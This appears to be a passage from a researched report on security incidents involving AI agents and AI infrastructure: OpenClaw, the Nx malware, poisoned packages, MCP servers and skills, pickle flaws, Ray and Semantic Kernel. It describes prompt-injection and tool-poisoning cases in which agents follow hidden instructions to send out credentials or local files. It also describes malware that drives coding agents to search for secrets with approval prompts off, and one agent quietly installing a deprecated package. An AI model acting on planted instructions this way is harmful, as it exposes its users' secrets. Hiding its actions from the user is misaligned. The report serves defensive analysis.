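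A patch can protect the settings from this tool, but the settings are also in a file in the owner's home folder. The security guide recommends making the file private to the owner's account, which does not keep out an agent running under that account. With sandboxing off and no approval prompts, an agent that can run shell commands can presumably edit the file directly. OpenClaw tells owners to treat anyone who can modify the file as a trusted operator. Its advisory says the model is not trusted, yet the default installation gives the model that access.

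Pairing and lists of approved senders stop a stranger from messaging the assistant, but they do not solve this problem, because the owner may ask it to read a stranger's email or web page. Even in a chat with approved senders, OpenClaw by default passes quoted messages from other people to the model. According to the guide, prompt injection "is not solved", and the project usually closes reports of it without action unless the attack also bypasses a login, a policy or the sandbox.

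The container answers IBM's argument much better. OpenClaw gives its standard container no network connection, no administrator rights and a system folder that programs inside can't change. It also does not share certain credential and system folders with the container, even if the owner relaxes other limits. If all of an agent's commands run in the container, the agent should be unable to rewrite the gateway outside it.

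The container can have bugs too. OSV's *CVE-2026-42434* (2026) describes one that let a sandboxed agent send its commands to a paired device instead. The flaw appeared in version 2026.4.5, and the maintainers fixed it in 2026.4.10. Unlike the weakness IBM describes, this was an ordinary coding mistake that a patch could remove.

IBM's argument is therefore right about the default installation, but "intrinsic" is too strong, because an owner can sandbox the agent to block access to its own settings and code. However, an agent without a network connection or access to the owner's files cannot do many of the tasks people install OpenClaw for, so some owners will keep the sandbox off and rely on the model to recognise an attack.

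### How often the model refused

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models did this. With each model, they ran OpenClaw through 47 scenarios, such as stealing passwords, installing a package with a misspelled name and hiding a command in encoded text. They then repeated the tests with an extra program that checked each tool call against known signs of danger and required human approval for risky calls.

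| Model | Blocked by OpenClaw and the model | Blocked with the extra program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 47 (83.0%) | 43 of 47 (91.5%) |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 of 47 (68.1%) | 34 of 47 (72.3%) |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 31 of 47 (66.0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 of 47 (27.7%) | 15 of 47 (31.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 47 (23.4%) | 12 of 47 (25.5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 of 47 (17.0%) | 9 of 47 (19.1%) |

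The choice of model mattered far more than the extra program. Across all six models, 156 attempts got through in the first round, and the program added only 18 blocks. It checked each tool call separately, so it could miss an attack that the agent carried out in several harmless-looking steps.

The paper reports that OpenClaw stopped only 17% of sandbox escapes, or 3 of 18 attempts across three scenarios. The "sandbox" was a folder in which the agent was supposed to stay, and the first round of tests recorded attempts to leave it without blocking them. The figure therefore measures whether a model declines to open a file elsewhere on the machine. It does not measure how well OpenClaw's container works.

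Many of the other scenarios were direct requests, for example to show the machine's network settings. An owner might reasonably ask for that, so a model that complied had not necessarily failed. The researchers also assumed that an attacker could not modify OpenClaw's source code, which leaves out part of the attack IBM worried about.

Only one scenario tested indirect prompt injection in a document. Shan and colleagues asked the agent to summarise a file that contained instructions to send the machine's environment variables, where owners often keep credentials, to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused in both rounds, and GPT's behaviour varied. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the instructions both times, even with the extra program running. One document is too little evidence to rank the models, but the test does show that an owner who leaves the sandbox off can lose credentials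 by asking for a summary.

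## The Nx compromise: poisoned packages, connectors and skills

Developers build most software, including AI tools, from packages, which are ready-made components on registries such as npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. Installing one package often installs dozens of others. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on many machines at once, as with the unauthorised Cline release.

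In August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects that had about six million installs a week. These versions stole credentials, as earlier malicious packages had, but they also prompted the AI agents already on victims' machines to help search for them.

### How the attacker got the publishing token

*S1ngularity*, the project's post-mortem by Strumpflohner, traces the theft to a small workflow that checked the titles of pull requests. The workflow involved no AI model. It copied each title into a shell command, so the runner executed any command the title contained.

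The team added the workflow on 21 August, and someone pointed out the flaw on X that evening. The next day the team removed the workflow from the main branch and thought this had solved the problem. According to the project's advisory, which GCVE (2025) reproduces with a timeline, they had also assumed that the flaw could not expose any secrets because that workflow had none.

They were wrong on both points. Older branches of the project still contained the workflow, and an outsider could choose which branch to send a pull request to. The workflow also ran with the project's permissions instead of the outsider's, which in the Nx repository included write access. GitHub had made read-only access the default in February 2023, but only for new repositories, so Nx still had the old setting.

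On 24 August the attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title, probably against one of the old branches. The commands obtained a GitHub token. Nx had protected its main branch, so the attacker could not use the token to change the official code, but could use it to start the publishing workflow with an altered script. The script sent the workflow's npm token to an outside address.

The first malicious releases appeared two days later, at 6:32 pm US Eastern time. Over the next two hours or so the attacker published 19 releases of eight packages, including eight versions of nx itself between 20.9.0 and 21.8.0. A user reported the problem on GitHub at 8:30 pm, a team member noticed at 9:58 pm, and npm removed most of the releases at 10:44 pm. The main package was exposed for four hours, as Strumpflohner says, but the timeline shows that two smaller ones, @nx/key and @nx/enterprise-cloud,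 stayed up until 6:20 the next morning.

Genuine Nx releases came with provenance, a signed record of the pipeline that built them. The malicious ones had none, which helped the team work out that they had come from outside that pipeline. But npm does not require provenance, so it installed them as usual.

Some victims had no Nx projects. The Nx extension for the code editor VS Code downloaded the latest version of nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor that evening was enough to run the malware.

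### Malware that prompted its victims' agents

The malware ran only on Linux and macOS. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) describes how the malware collected tokens and other secrets, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. The attacker needed no server to receive them, but anyone else could download them for about eight hours. The malware also changed the victim's command-line settings so that opening a new terminal would try to shut down the computer.

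The malware checked whether the victim had the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. It ran any it found with approval prompts turned off and instructed them to list files that might hold something valuable. It then uploaded those files. Because the tools were already logged in, the victims paid for the search.

Earlier malware had also called AI models. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* starts with LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. Calling a model gives an attacker some flexibility, and a plain-English request may get past security software that looks for known malicious code. But the attack can also fail in more ways, and in the Nx case it mostly did.

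Two security companies analysed the leaked data, and their counts differ:

| | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| First leak | over 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Distinct secrets | over 2,000 | 2,349, about half still valid |
| Victims with an AI tool installed | about 50% | 33% |
| AI step worked | under 25% of cases | 95 of 366 systems (26%) |
| Private repositories later made public | over 6,700 | 10,767 |

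The two success rates are close, but GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity attack* (2025) counts the systems where the AI tool wrote the list of files, while Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts the cases where data left the machine through the AI step.

Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attacker rewrote the prompt at least twice during the evening, and a version that described the task as penetration testing led to more refusals. Gemini refused less often, but its harness blocked almost a quarter of the attempts by confining the model to the current folder. In many other cases the tool searched only the folder where Nx was installed and listed 14 or 15 harmless files. Some tools had run out of credit or were not set up properly.

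Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files from the AI step. GitGuardian counted over 1,100 valid credentials in the first leak, so the non-AI part of the malware evidently stole most of them. A simple search for file names would probably have worked better for the attacker than the AI tools.

GitGuardian suggests that the refusals may be a valuable security control. They helped, but Claude didn't refuse about three quarters of the requests it received, and the attacker was improvising. Gemini's folder limit stopped about the same share of attempts as Claude's refusals, and it doesn't depend on how the attacker words the prompt.

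The stolen GitHub tokens did more harm than the files. On 28 August the attacker began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted at least 480 affected accounts, two thirds of them belonging to organisations. GitGuardian found 82,901 more secrets in the exposed repositories, 11,168 of them valid. The two companies' repository counts differ widely, and neither explains why. A third wave began on 31 August and exposed over 500 repositories from a single organisation.

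Much of this was avoidable. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the first leaked data. The figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most had not known they were affected.

Nx has not published its own total of victims or losses. It no longer keeps a permanent npm token, and a team member has to approve each release with a second factor. Outsiders' pull requests can't start a workflow until a team member approves it.

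### LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning

Nx is a general programming tool, and some of its users happened to have AI agents. In 2026 attackers also poisoned packages made only for AI work.

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to call models from many companies. Many operators run it as a proxy, a server that forwards requests to those models. According to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, one proxy can hold the keys for every model provider it uses and may also have access to internal services.

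LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, published on PyPI on 24 March 2026. They searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malicious code ran even if the victim never used LiteLLM.

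The attackers broke in through a security scanner called Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy without fixing which version to use, and so picked up a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM that were stored there, though it did not need them. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, present this as their current understanding, and they had hired Google's Mandiant to check it.

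It is unclear how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the start. By that account, researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed, because a bug in the malware crashed their computer. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems, and that longer period is the safer one for operators to use.

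Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its components. LiteLLM has not said how many others installed the bad versions or what they lost.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, followed on 30 April. Lightning AI's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), names versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as malicious and recommends going back to 2.6.1. It describes code that harvests credentials but does not say how many victims there were. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account and says the malware also published infected versions of other packages. Lightning AI had not confirmed a cause when it last updated the advisory on 12 May.

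Malware that spreads this way caused much wider damage over the next two months. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that one wave compromised more than 170 packages and two OpenAI employees' devices. The malware also exploited the configuration files of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor so it could run again later. Attacks through such files can work without the model's cooperation, as Check Point's attacks on Claude Code did.

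### What connectors and skills add

MCP servers and skills often come from the same registries as ordinary packages. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) points out that they have the same weaknesses, such as stolen maintainer accounts and malicious uploads. Models add another weakness by inventing package names, which an attacker can then register.

MCP servers and skills differ from packages mainly in that they can supply instructions as well as code. An MCP server sends the model a description of each tool it offers, and later the results of each call. Either can contain a prompt injection. When the injection is in a tool's description, security researchers call it tool poisoning. The server's code may do nothing suspicious, because the agent carries out the attack with permissions it already has. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*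 (2025) partly blames the programs that connect models to these servers, because they turn the model's output into tool calls without verifying it.

Someone other than the server's owner can also plant the instructions. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes an attack called ContextCrush. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor for help, and the agent fetches documentation through a service called Context7. Hidden instructions in the documentation tell the agent to read local files and copy them into a GitHub issue that the attacker can see, while the developer sees what looks like ordinary help with code.

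A remote MCP server can change after an operator has reviewed it. It runs on the publisher's machines, so the publisher can alter the code or the tool descriptions without the operator installing anything. Local servers can change too, since many operators set them to fetch the latest version whenever the agent starts.

A server address can also change owners. OX Security, a software supply-chain security company, checked 5,095 server addresses from three public registries. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports that over 2% no longer led anywhere and some of their domain names were for sale. Whoever bought one could impersonate the old server to every agent that still had the address.

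Skills are usually files that stay the same until the user updates them, so Noma Security, whose analysis Help Net Security summarises, considers them more resistant to this kind of switch. But they are harder to monitor. An operator can log each call to an MCP server and the reply, but for a skill can log only that the agent loaded it. If the agent later deletes a file, nobody can be sure which sentence in which skill led to it.

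Attackers have found a way around the first advantage. In August 2026 Zenity Labs described criminals who copied popular skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by Vercel, and published them under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies were harmless at first, and the attackers added instructions to steal credentials only after the copies had gained a good download count. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million installs. There were likely fewer victims than installs, since one person can install a skill many times and some installs probably came before the change. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they were told about, but installed copies stay on users' machines until the users delete them.

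### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the marketplace where users of OpenClaw, which by default has all its owner's permissions, share skills.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Snyk's *ToxicSkills*, a February 2026 audit of 3,984 skills, found a critical problem in 534 of them (13.4%) and at least one flaw in 1,467 (36.8%). Most of these were not necessarily attacks, since a skill counts as flawed even if, for example, its author carelessly left a key in it. *Technical Report* (2026), a paper on the same problem, also flags skills with direct access to bank accounts or trading platforms, though it notes that such access is not malicious in itself. Its researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, which would be about 2% of the skills in Snyk's audit.

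Snyk's largest figure, 1,467 flawed skills, covers badly stored passwords and risky outside content, not only attacks. Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier* wrongly describes all 1,467 as "malicious payloads", and Straiker is also wrong to write that a third of the skills contained prompt injection.

The 76 are best read as a minimum, and the number of real attacks may still be much higher. Obot also reports that the Chinese security company Antiy found 1,184 poisoned skills on ClawHub, all from one campaign called ClawHavoc. Straiker judged about 5% of the ClawHub skills it analysed to be malicious or dangerous. These counts use different samples and definitions, and only the 76 come with a clear statement that a person checked each one.

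### OX Security's study of 542,207 components

OX Security published a much larger study covering July to October 2026. It analysed 542,207 open-source components, including npm and PyPI packages, MCP servers and skills, and flagged the suspicious ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports what OX found in the two newer categories:

| Among flagged components | MCP servers | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
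| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | 0% |

These are percentages of the components that OX had already flagged, so the 22% for prompt injection applies to flagged MCP servers, not all of them. Infosecurity Magazine does not give the number of flagged servers, so the share of all servers could be tiny or substantial. The figures support the narrower claim that a scanner looking only for malicious code will miss many of the bad servers and skills. The 0% for skills is unsurprising, because an agent reads a skill's instructions instead of running an installer.

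OX also reports that 44%, apparently again of the flagged skills, contained instructions to send data out. Legitimate skills may also need to send data, so a reviewer would have to check what each one sends and to whom.

Of the malicious servers OX found, 82% were malicious in the first version it saw, so at most 18% could have turned malicious while OX was watching. A careful first review might therefore catch more than the worry about servers changing after review suggests. But 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where OX could not verify the code, and some may have had a clean version before OX first looked. OX could identify the source's owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

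### Who has to fix it?

In April 2026 OX claimed to have found a flaw in the design of MCP. It concerns STDIO, the method for connecting to an MCP server on the same machine. The harness starts the server with a command from its settings. OX found that Anthropic's software runs whatever command it receives, even if the command does not start an MCP server.

On a developer's own laptop this is mostly harmless, since the developer chose the command. But GPT Researcher, a research tool OX had been testing, let its users configure their own MCP servers. When someone else hosts such a tool, any user who can reach that setting can run commands on the host's machine. OX reports that it ran commands on six live company services and that its work led to ten CVEs. It estimates that up to 200,000 servers could be vulnerable, though that depends on how many let outsiders supply the command.

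ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes Anthropic's reply that it does "not consider this a valid security vulnerability", because the user must approve the settings change. LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used, also called the behaviour expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and to make developers responsible for securing their own code. OX Security answered that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them should not each have to discover the same danger. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* still calls the behaviour a systemic flaw.

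Anthropic is right that a program for starting other programs has to accept a command, and that program can't check whether the person who supplied the command was authorized to do so. GPT Researcher could have checked. Anthropic's point about user approval is weaker, because on a hosted service the user who approves the command may be the attacker. OX also makes a good argument that the number of products with the same mistake suggests an unsafe default. Anthropic could have required hosted services to turn STDIO on deliberately, without changing anything for people on their own laptops.

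Pillar Security had a similar dispute with the maintainers of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Pillar gave a flaw involving malicious remote MCP servers a severity score of 9.8, while the maintainers placed such servers outside their threat model. Their position makes sense if it means that users should connect only to servers they trust. But users connect to a remote server to use its tools, and a score of 9.8 implies that the attacker gets far more than that. The server can also change owners or behaviour later, so the user's initial decision to trust it is a poor reason to leave the agent unprotected. The score may still be too high, because attacks rated 9.8 normally need no action by the victim, and here somebody presumably has to add the server first.

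OX tested Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an old model. A malicious server asked for a harmless file, and the user chose to always allow such requests. The server then asked for a file of secrets and got it without another prompt. Anthropic also relied on the user's consent, replying that the permission is documented to work this way. A newer model might have refused, but Anthropic does not regard the model's judgement as a security boundary.

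Some MCP servers have no maintainer left to take responsibility for them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on a Glow Labs study of sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98% of them, the old name seems to have come from the agent's training data. The sample included only such sessions, so it does not show how often agents make this mistake. But npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of these packages since July 2025.

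Glow found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst lets a prompt injection turn permission to browse the web into permission to run any command. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the project in May 2025. Nobody has reported an attack, but the flaws will not be patched, and npm's rules prevent owners from removing packages that are still this popular.

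Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow would like the makers of harnesses to block such servers, though he thinks this works only if all of them do it. Even a single maker that blocked them would protect its own users. The maintainers have offered to consider marking the package as deprecated, which shows a warning to anyone who installs it, but that may not help much when an agent does the installing. In one session Glow examined, the agent looked up a package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

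## LLaMA-Factory: model files that run code when loaded

Developers generally know that installing a package runs someone else's code, but fewer expect this from loading a model file, because a model is mostly a large collection of numbers. LLaMA-Factory is a popular open-source tool for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. A June 2025 advisory described a flaw in it, CVE-2025-53002, that let an attacker use a file downloaded as part of a model to take over the machine doing the training.

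### What a pickle stores

A Python program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as lists, dictionaries and tables of numbers. Python's built-in format for saving them is pickle. A pickle file contains a series of instructions for building the objects again, and deserialization means carrying out those instructions:

1. Simple instructions create numbers, pieces of text and lists.
2. For a more complicated object, the file gives the name of a Python function that can build it.
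3. A further instruction calls that function with values from the file, and the result becomes part of the rebuilt object.

This lets pickle save almost any object, including types its designers didn't anticipate. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, which can be one that runs system commands, and Python calls it while still reading the file.

A program can load a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, without calling any function named in the model file. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes for each number, the program needs to know only the table's name, its shape, the type of number and where the data starts. It can then copy the 33,554,432 bytes into memory. Pickle became common for models because PyTorch, a widely used library for training them, adopted it as its normal way of saving. It was also convenient for storing settings and training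 progress along with the weights.

### Safetensors, restricted loading and scanners

Hugging Face developed a format called safetensors that stores only what the example needs. A short header lists each table's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers, and the format has no way to name a function.

Safetensors protects only the file that uses it. Some programs look for a safetensors file first and load a pickle file if there isn't one, so an attacker can leave out the safetensors file. The format also can't show whether somebody trained the model to behave badly.

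PyTorch has a setting called weights_only for people who still need pickle files. It blocks any function that is not on a short list of those needed to rebuild weights, and it has been on by default since version 2.6. Some older files contain other objects and will not load with the setting on, which tempts users to turn it off. Turning it on in a version before 2.6 is not enough, because those versions have a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, that lets a specially made file run code despite the restriction.

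Some models have designs that standard software can't run, so their repositories include Python files to run them. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally executes these files only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code. The author's code then runs with the user's permissions, even if the weights are in the safetensors format. If the author later changes the code, the user can end up running the new version unless they have requested one exact version of the repository.

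File scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them and check for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Like the lists of commands in coding agents, this list is likely to be incomplete. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that used damaged pickle files to get past Hugging Face's scanner. Python runs a pickle's instructions in order, so it ran the malicious part before it reached the damage and stopped with an error. A scan can catch crude attacks, but a clean result does not prove that a file is safe.

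### CVE-2025-53002: from a path to a running program

Fine-tuning often leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small extra set called an adapter. LLaMA-Factory has a web page where users choose their settings, including the location of an adapter to start from. The location can be a repository on Hugging Face. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1576* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which traces what happened next:

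1. The web page passed the location to the training program.
2. The program looked there for a file with the weights of a value head, a small component that turns the model's output into a score. It downloaded the file if necessary.
3. It opened the file with PyTorch's loading function and did not turn on weights_only.

LLaMA-Factory accepted any PyTorch version from 2.0, so on many machines the default gave no protection either. Code in the value-head file would run on the server with LLaMA-Factory's permissions.

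An attacker with access to the web page could enter the address of a repository they had prepared. The severity score of 8.3 is based on this kind of attack, which requires some basic access but no help from a victim. An attacker could also publish an attractive adapter and wait for a user to load it. Keeping strangers away from the web page would stop only the first kind of attack.

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-53002* lists version 0.9.4 as the fix. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025) still listed "no solution available yet". An operator who checked only GitLab's database could have kept running a vulnerable version even though a fix existed. Operators should also update PyTorch because of the flaw in its older restricted mode.

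The LLaMA-Factory project had received a warning two months earlier. OSV's *GHSA-f2f7-gj54-6vpv* (2025) describes the same unsafe loading in one of the project's scripts. That flaw had a severity score of only 6.1, partly because an attacker needed access to the machine and a user's cooperation. Searching the whole project for the same function call would probably have found the value-head problem too.

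### The same mistake in ms-swift

ms-swift is another open-source tool for fine-tuning, and it also has a web page where users can choose an adapter. Its page does not call the loading code directly. It builds a command that starts a separate training program, and that program loads the adapter with the same PyTorch function. Someone who followed only the calls between functions in the code could miss the connection.

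OSV's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* (31 July 2025) confirms that a malicious adapter could run commands when ms-swift loaded it with a PyTorch version older than 2.6. The people who reported the flaw had tested one route and warned that the code contained others. From ms-swift 3.7, the maintainers stopped using PyTorch's loading function altogether. This is a stronger fix than adding a setting in one place because it doesn't depend on finding every route.

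The ms-swift advisory gives a score of 6.6, well below LLaMA-Factory's 8.3. The two scores use different versions of CVSS and describe different attacks. The ms-swift score is based on a user having to load the malicious adapter, while the LLaMA-Factory score is based on the attacker entering the adapter's location.

A day later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-50472* (2025) described another flaw in ms-swift. Versions up to 2.6.1 read a model's stored details from a pickle file, which an attacker could hide in a harmless-looking download. The code used Python's own pickle loader, so PyTorch's safer default would not have helped.

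### How often flaws recur

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, used these two tools as an example of a wider problem. They collected 688 GitHub repositories of reusable AI software, more than half of them for building or running agents. Developers started 262 of these projects in 2025 and another 148 in the first three months of 2026. Many do similar jobs. The researchers compared seven training tools on eight common features and found that six of the tools shared five of those features.

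They also collected 251 public vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024. For 232 of them, public sources explained how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Four patterns stood out across projects:

- requests that exhaust a server's memory or processing power (16 flaws in 4 projects)
- ways around access controls (13 in 4)
- a server that fetches any web address an attacker supplies (11 in 7)
- unsafe deserialization while loading a model (9 in 5).

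The four patterns cover 49 flaws, about a fifth of those with enough detail. All 251 vulnerabilities come from only 18 projects, so they are weak evidence of how common such flaws are in the other 670. The study does show that separate teams have made the same mistakes while building the same features. Maintainers should check their own code when a similar project publishes an advisory.

Dong and colleagues built InfraScope to do this automatically. It uses AI agents to work out what made a known flaw possible, find the parts of another project that do the same job as the flawed code, and search those parts first. If it finds a likely match, it tries to exploit the flaw in an isolated copy of the project. The researchers gave it eight known flaws and 20 projects to search, and compared it with Claude Code and Vulnhalla, a tool that uses a language model to sort the results of conventional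 code analysis.

| Tool | Real flaws | False alarms | Reports that were correct | Share of 69 flaws found | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 24 | 7 | 77% | 35% | 52 million |
| Claude Code | 25 | 39 | 39% | 36% | 384 million |
| Vulnhalla | 10 | 16 | 38% | 14% | 15 million |

InfraScope's main advantage is that it wastes less of a maintainer's time. It found nearly the same number of flaws as Claude Code, but raised far fewer false alarms and used about a seventh of the tokens. Half of its 24 matches came from the LLaMA-Factory flaw, which led it to unsafe loading in three other projects.

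It still missed 45 of the 69 flaws. The true share it missed is probably higher, because the 69 include only flaws that at least one of the three tools reported. It missed many of them because its search was limited to three rounds. In the project with the most missed flaws, a longer search found them by the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

The researchers report more than 20 previously unknown flaws across the benchmark and a separate test on OpenClaw. Maintainers had acknowledged 11, and four had CVE numbers. In the OpenClaw test, InfraScope misclassified part of the code and began searching in irrelevant places. It found the last of three flaws only after a researcher corrected the mistake.

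The paper also credits InfraScope with finding the ms-swift flaw. The advisory for that flaw came out in July 2025, before the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used in the paper's evaluation. An earlier version of the tool may have found the flaw, or people may have done the same search by hand. Wiz's *GHSA-r54c-2xmf-2cf3* credits a security team at Tencent, where three of the paper's authors work.

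More computing power would not fix the cause of most of the false alarms. For example, InfraScope reported a notebook program for executing whatever code the user entered, which is what a notebook is for. Deciding whether this is a flaw requires knowing who is supposed to have access.

### ShadowMQ: unsafe code copied between servers

Pickle can also be dangerous when a program receives objects over a network. A large model may need several processors or machines, and the programs that run its parts have to exchange messages. Many serving programs do this with a library called ZeroMQ, whose Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and unpickles it. An attacker who can send a message to that function can run code on the server without giving the operator a model file.

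In 2024 Oligo Security, a company that sells software for detecting attacks, found this in Meta's Llama Stack. The server accepted messages without checking who had sent them. Oligo then found nearly the same code in five other serving programs and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Their makers responded differently:

| Program | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format, in October 2024 |
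| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Began checking that each message came from a holder of a secret key, in May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made an incomplete fix |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Not fixed when Oligo published |

DigiconAsia points out that vLLM's old engine was still vulnerable, so operators who had chosen to keep it got no protection from the new default.

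Oligo attributes the flaw's spread to copying. The evidence is strong for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with a note saying it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also reports that Modular borrowed from both projects. It gives less evidence for the others, and because a popular library provides the unsafe function, some teams could have chosen it independently. Either way, each project had to be fixed separately.

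The severity depends heavily on who can reach the server. The Hacker News (2025) lists two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI servers. Some of the connections may belong to programs that don't use pickle, so the total is not a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo demonstrated attacks on the NVIDIA and Modular programs but reported no real victims.

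Three more cases of unsafe deserialization in SGLang, found by Orca Security, became public in 2026. Two of them let a stranger run code on any SGLang server that exposed certain features to the network, either for generating images and other media or for splitting a model's work between machines.

### ShadowRay: attacks on open clusters

Criminals have attacked AI clusters through Ray without needing a malicious pickle. Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that spreads Python programs across many computers. A user submits a program through its Jobs API, and Ray runs it on the cluster. Ray did not require a password or token, so anyone who could reach the API could run code on the cluster's machines.

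Security researchers reported Ray's missing authentication in 2023 along with four other flaws. Oligo Security writes that Anyscale fixed the other four in Ray 2.8.1 but disputed this one. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* includes Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation says it is only for use in a strictly controlled network.

Oligo reported that most scanning tools gave no warning of the flaw because it was disputed, and that many development teams did not know it affected them. Attackers exploited it from September 2023 to March 2024 and, according to Oligo, compromised thousands of servers.

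Attackers were capturing Ray clusters again in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a campaign that used captured clusters to find and infect others. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attackers used the clusters' NVIDIA processors to mine cryptocurrency. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* adds that a language model wrote some of their malicious code. The cloud security company Aviatrix says that nobody has confirmed any data theft, although anyone who can run programs on a training cluster can probably read what is stored there.

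Ray's missing check is an unsafe default. Anyscale reasonably points out that Ray is meant to run submitted programs, and an operator who put the cluster on the open internet ignored its instructions. But a warning in the documentation doesn't protect someone who misses it or misconfigures a firewall, and after the first campaign Anyscale knew that many people had done so.

Ray 2.52.0 eventually added a token check, but Anyscale left it off by default. That default has its own vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-34351, which Aviatrix lists with a severity score of 9.8, the same as the original flaw.

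### Semantic Kernel: when a model's answer becomes code

An attacker could have exploited all of these flaws without any output from the model, but two flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents, depended on the model's output. Microsoft (2026) found and fixed both and published an account in May 2026.

For CVE-2026-26030, Microsoft's researchers built an agent that searches for hotels. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool and supplies "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel inserted that word into a line of Python and ran the line to filter the hotels. An attacker could use prompt injection to get the model to supply a "city" that closed the quoted string early and continued with more Python. This is the same mistake that allows SQL injection, except that here a language model passes on the attacker's text.

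The developers had added a check that rejected code containing certain dangerous names and ran the rest without Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers found a way to run a system command without using the forbidden names or the missing functions.

After the fix, the filter allows only a few harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic. The flaw affected agents that used the Python package before version 1.39.4 with its in-memory data store and default search filter. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* gives the flaw a score of 9.9, while MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) gives it 10.

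CVE-2026-25592 let an attacker escape a sandbox in Semantic Kernel, even though the sandbox itself worked correctly. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's Python code in an isolated environment on Microsoft's cloud, and a helper function copies finished files from there to the operator's machine. Microsoft meant this function only for developers, but a developer had accidentally marked it as a tool that the model could call, and nothing limited where it could save a file. An attacker could have the agent create a malicious program in the sandbox, then copy it to the Windows startup folder, where it would run when the user signed in.

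Microsoft removed the marking in version 1.71.0 of the .NET edition and added a check on where files may go. The function for copying files into the sandbox had a similar problem, since it accepted any file on the machine, including ones with passwords or keys. These uploads are now off by default, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592*.

Microsoft concludes that the model "isn't the issue", because it translated a request into a tool call as designed. That argument is convincing for these two flaws, because ordinary code can refuse a strange city name or a forbidden folder even after a prompt injection has succeeded. Microsoft advises developers to treat anything the model can put into a tool call as if an attacker had written it.

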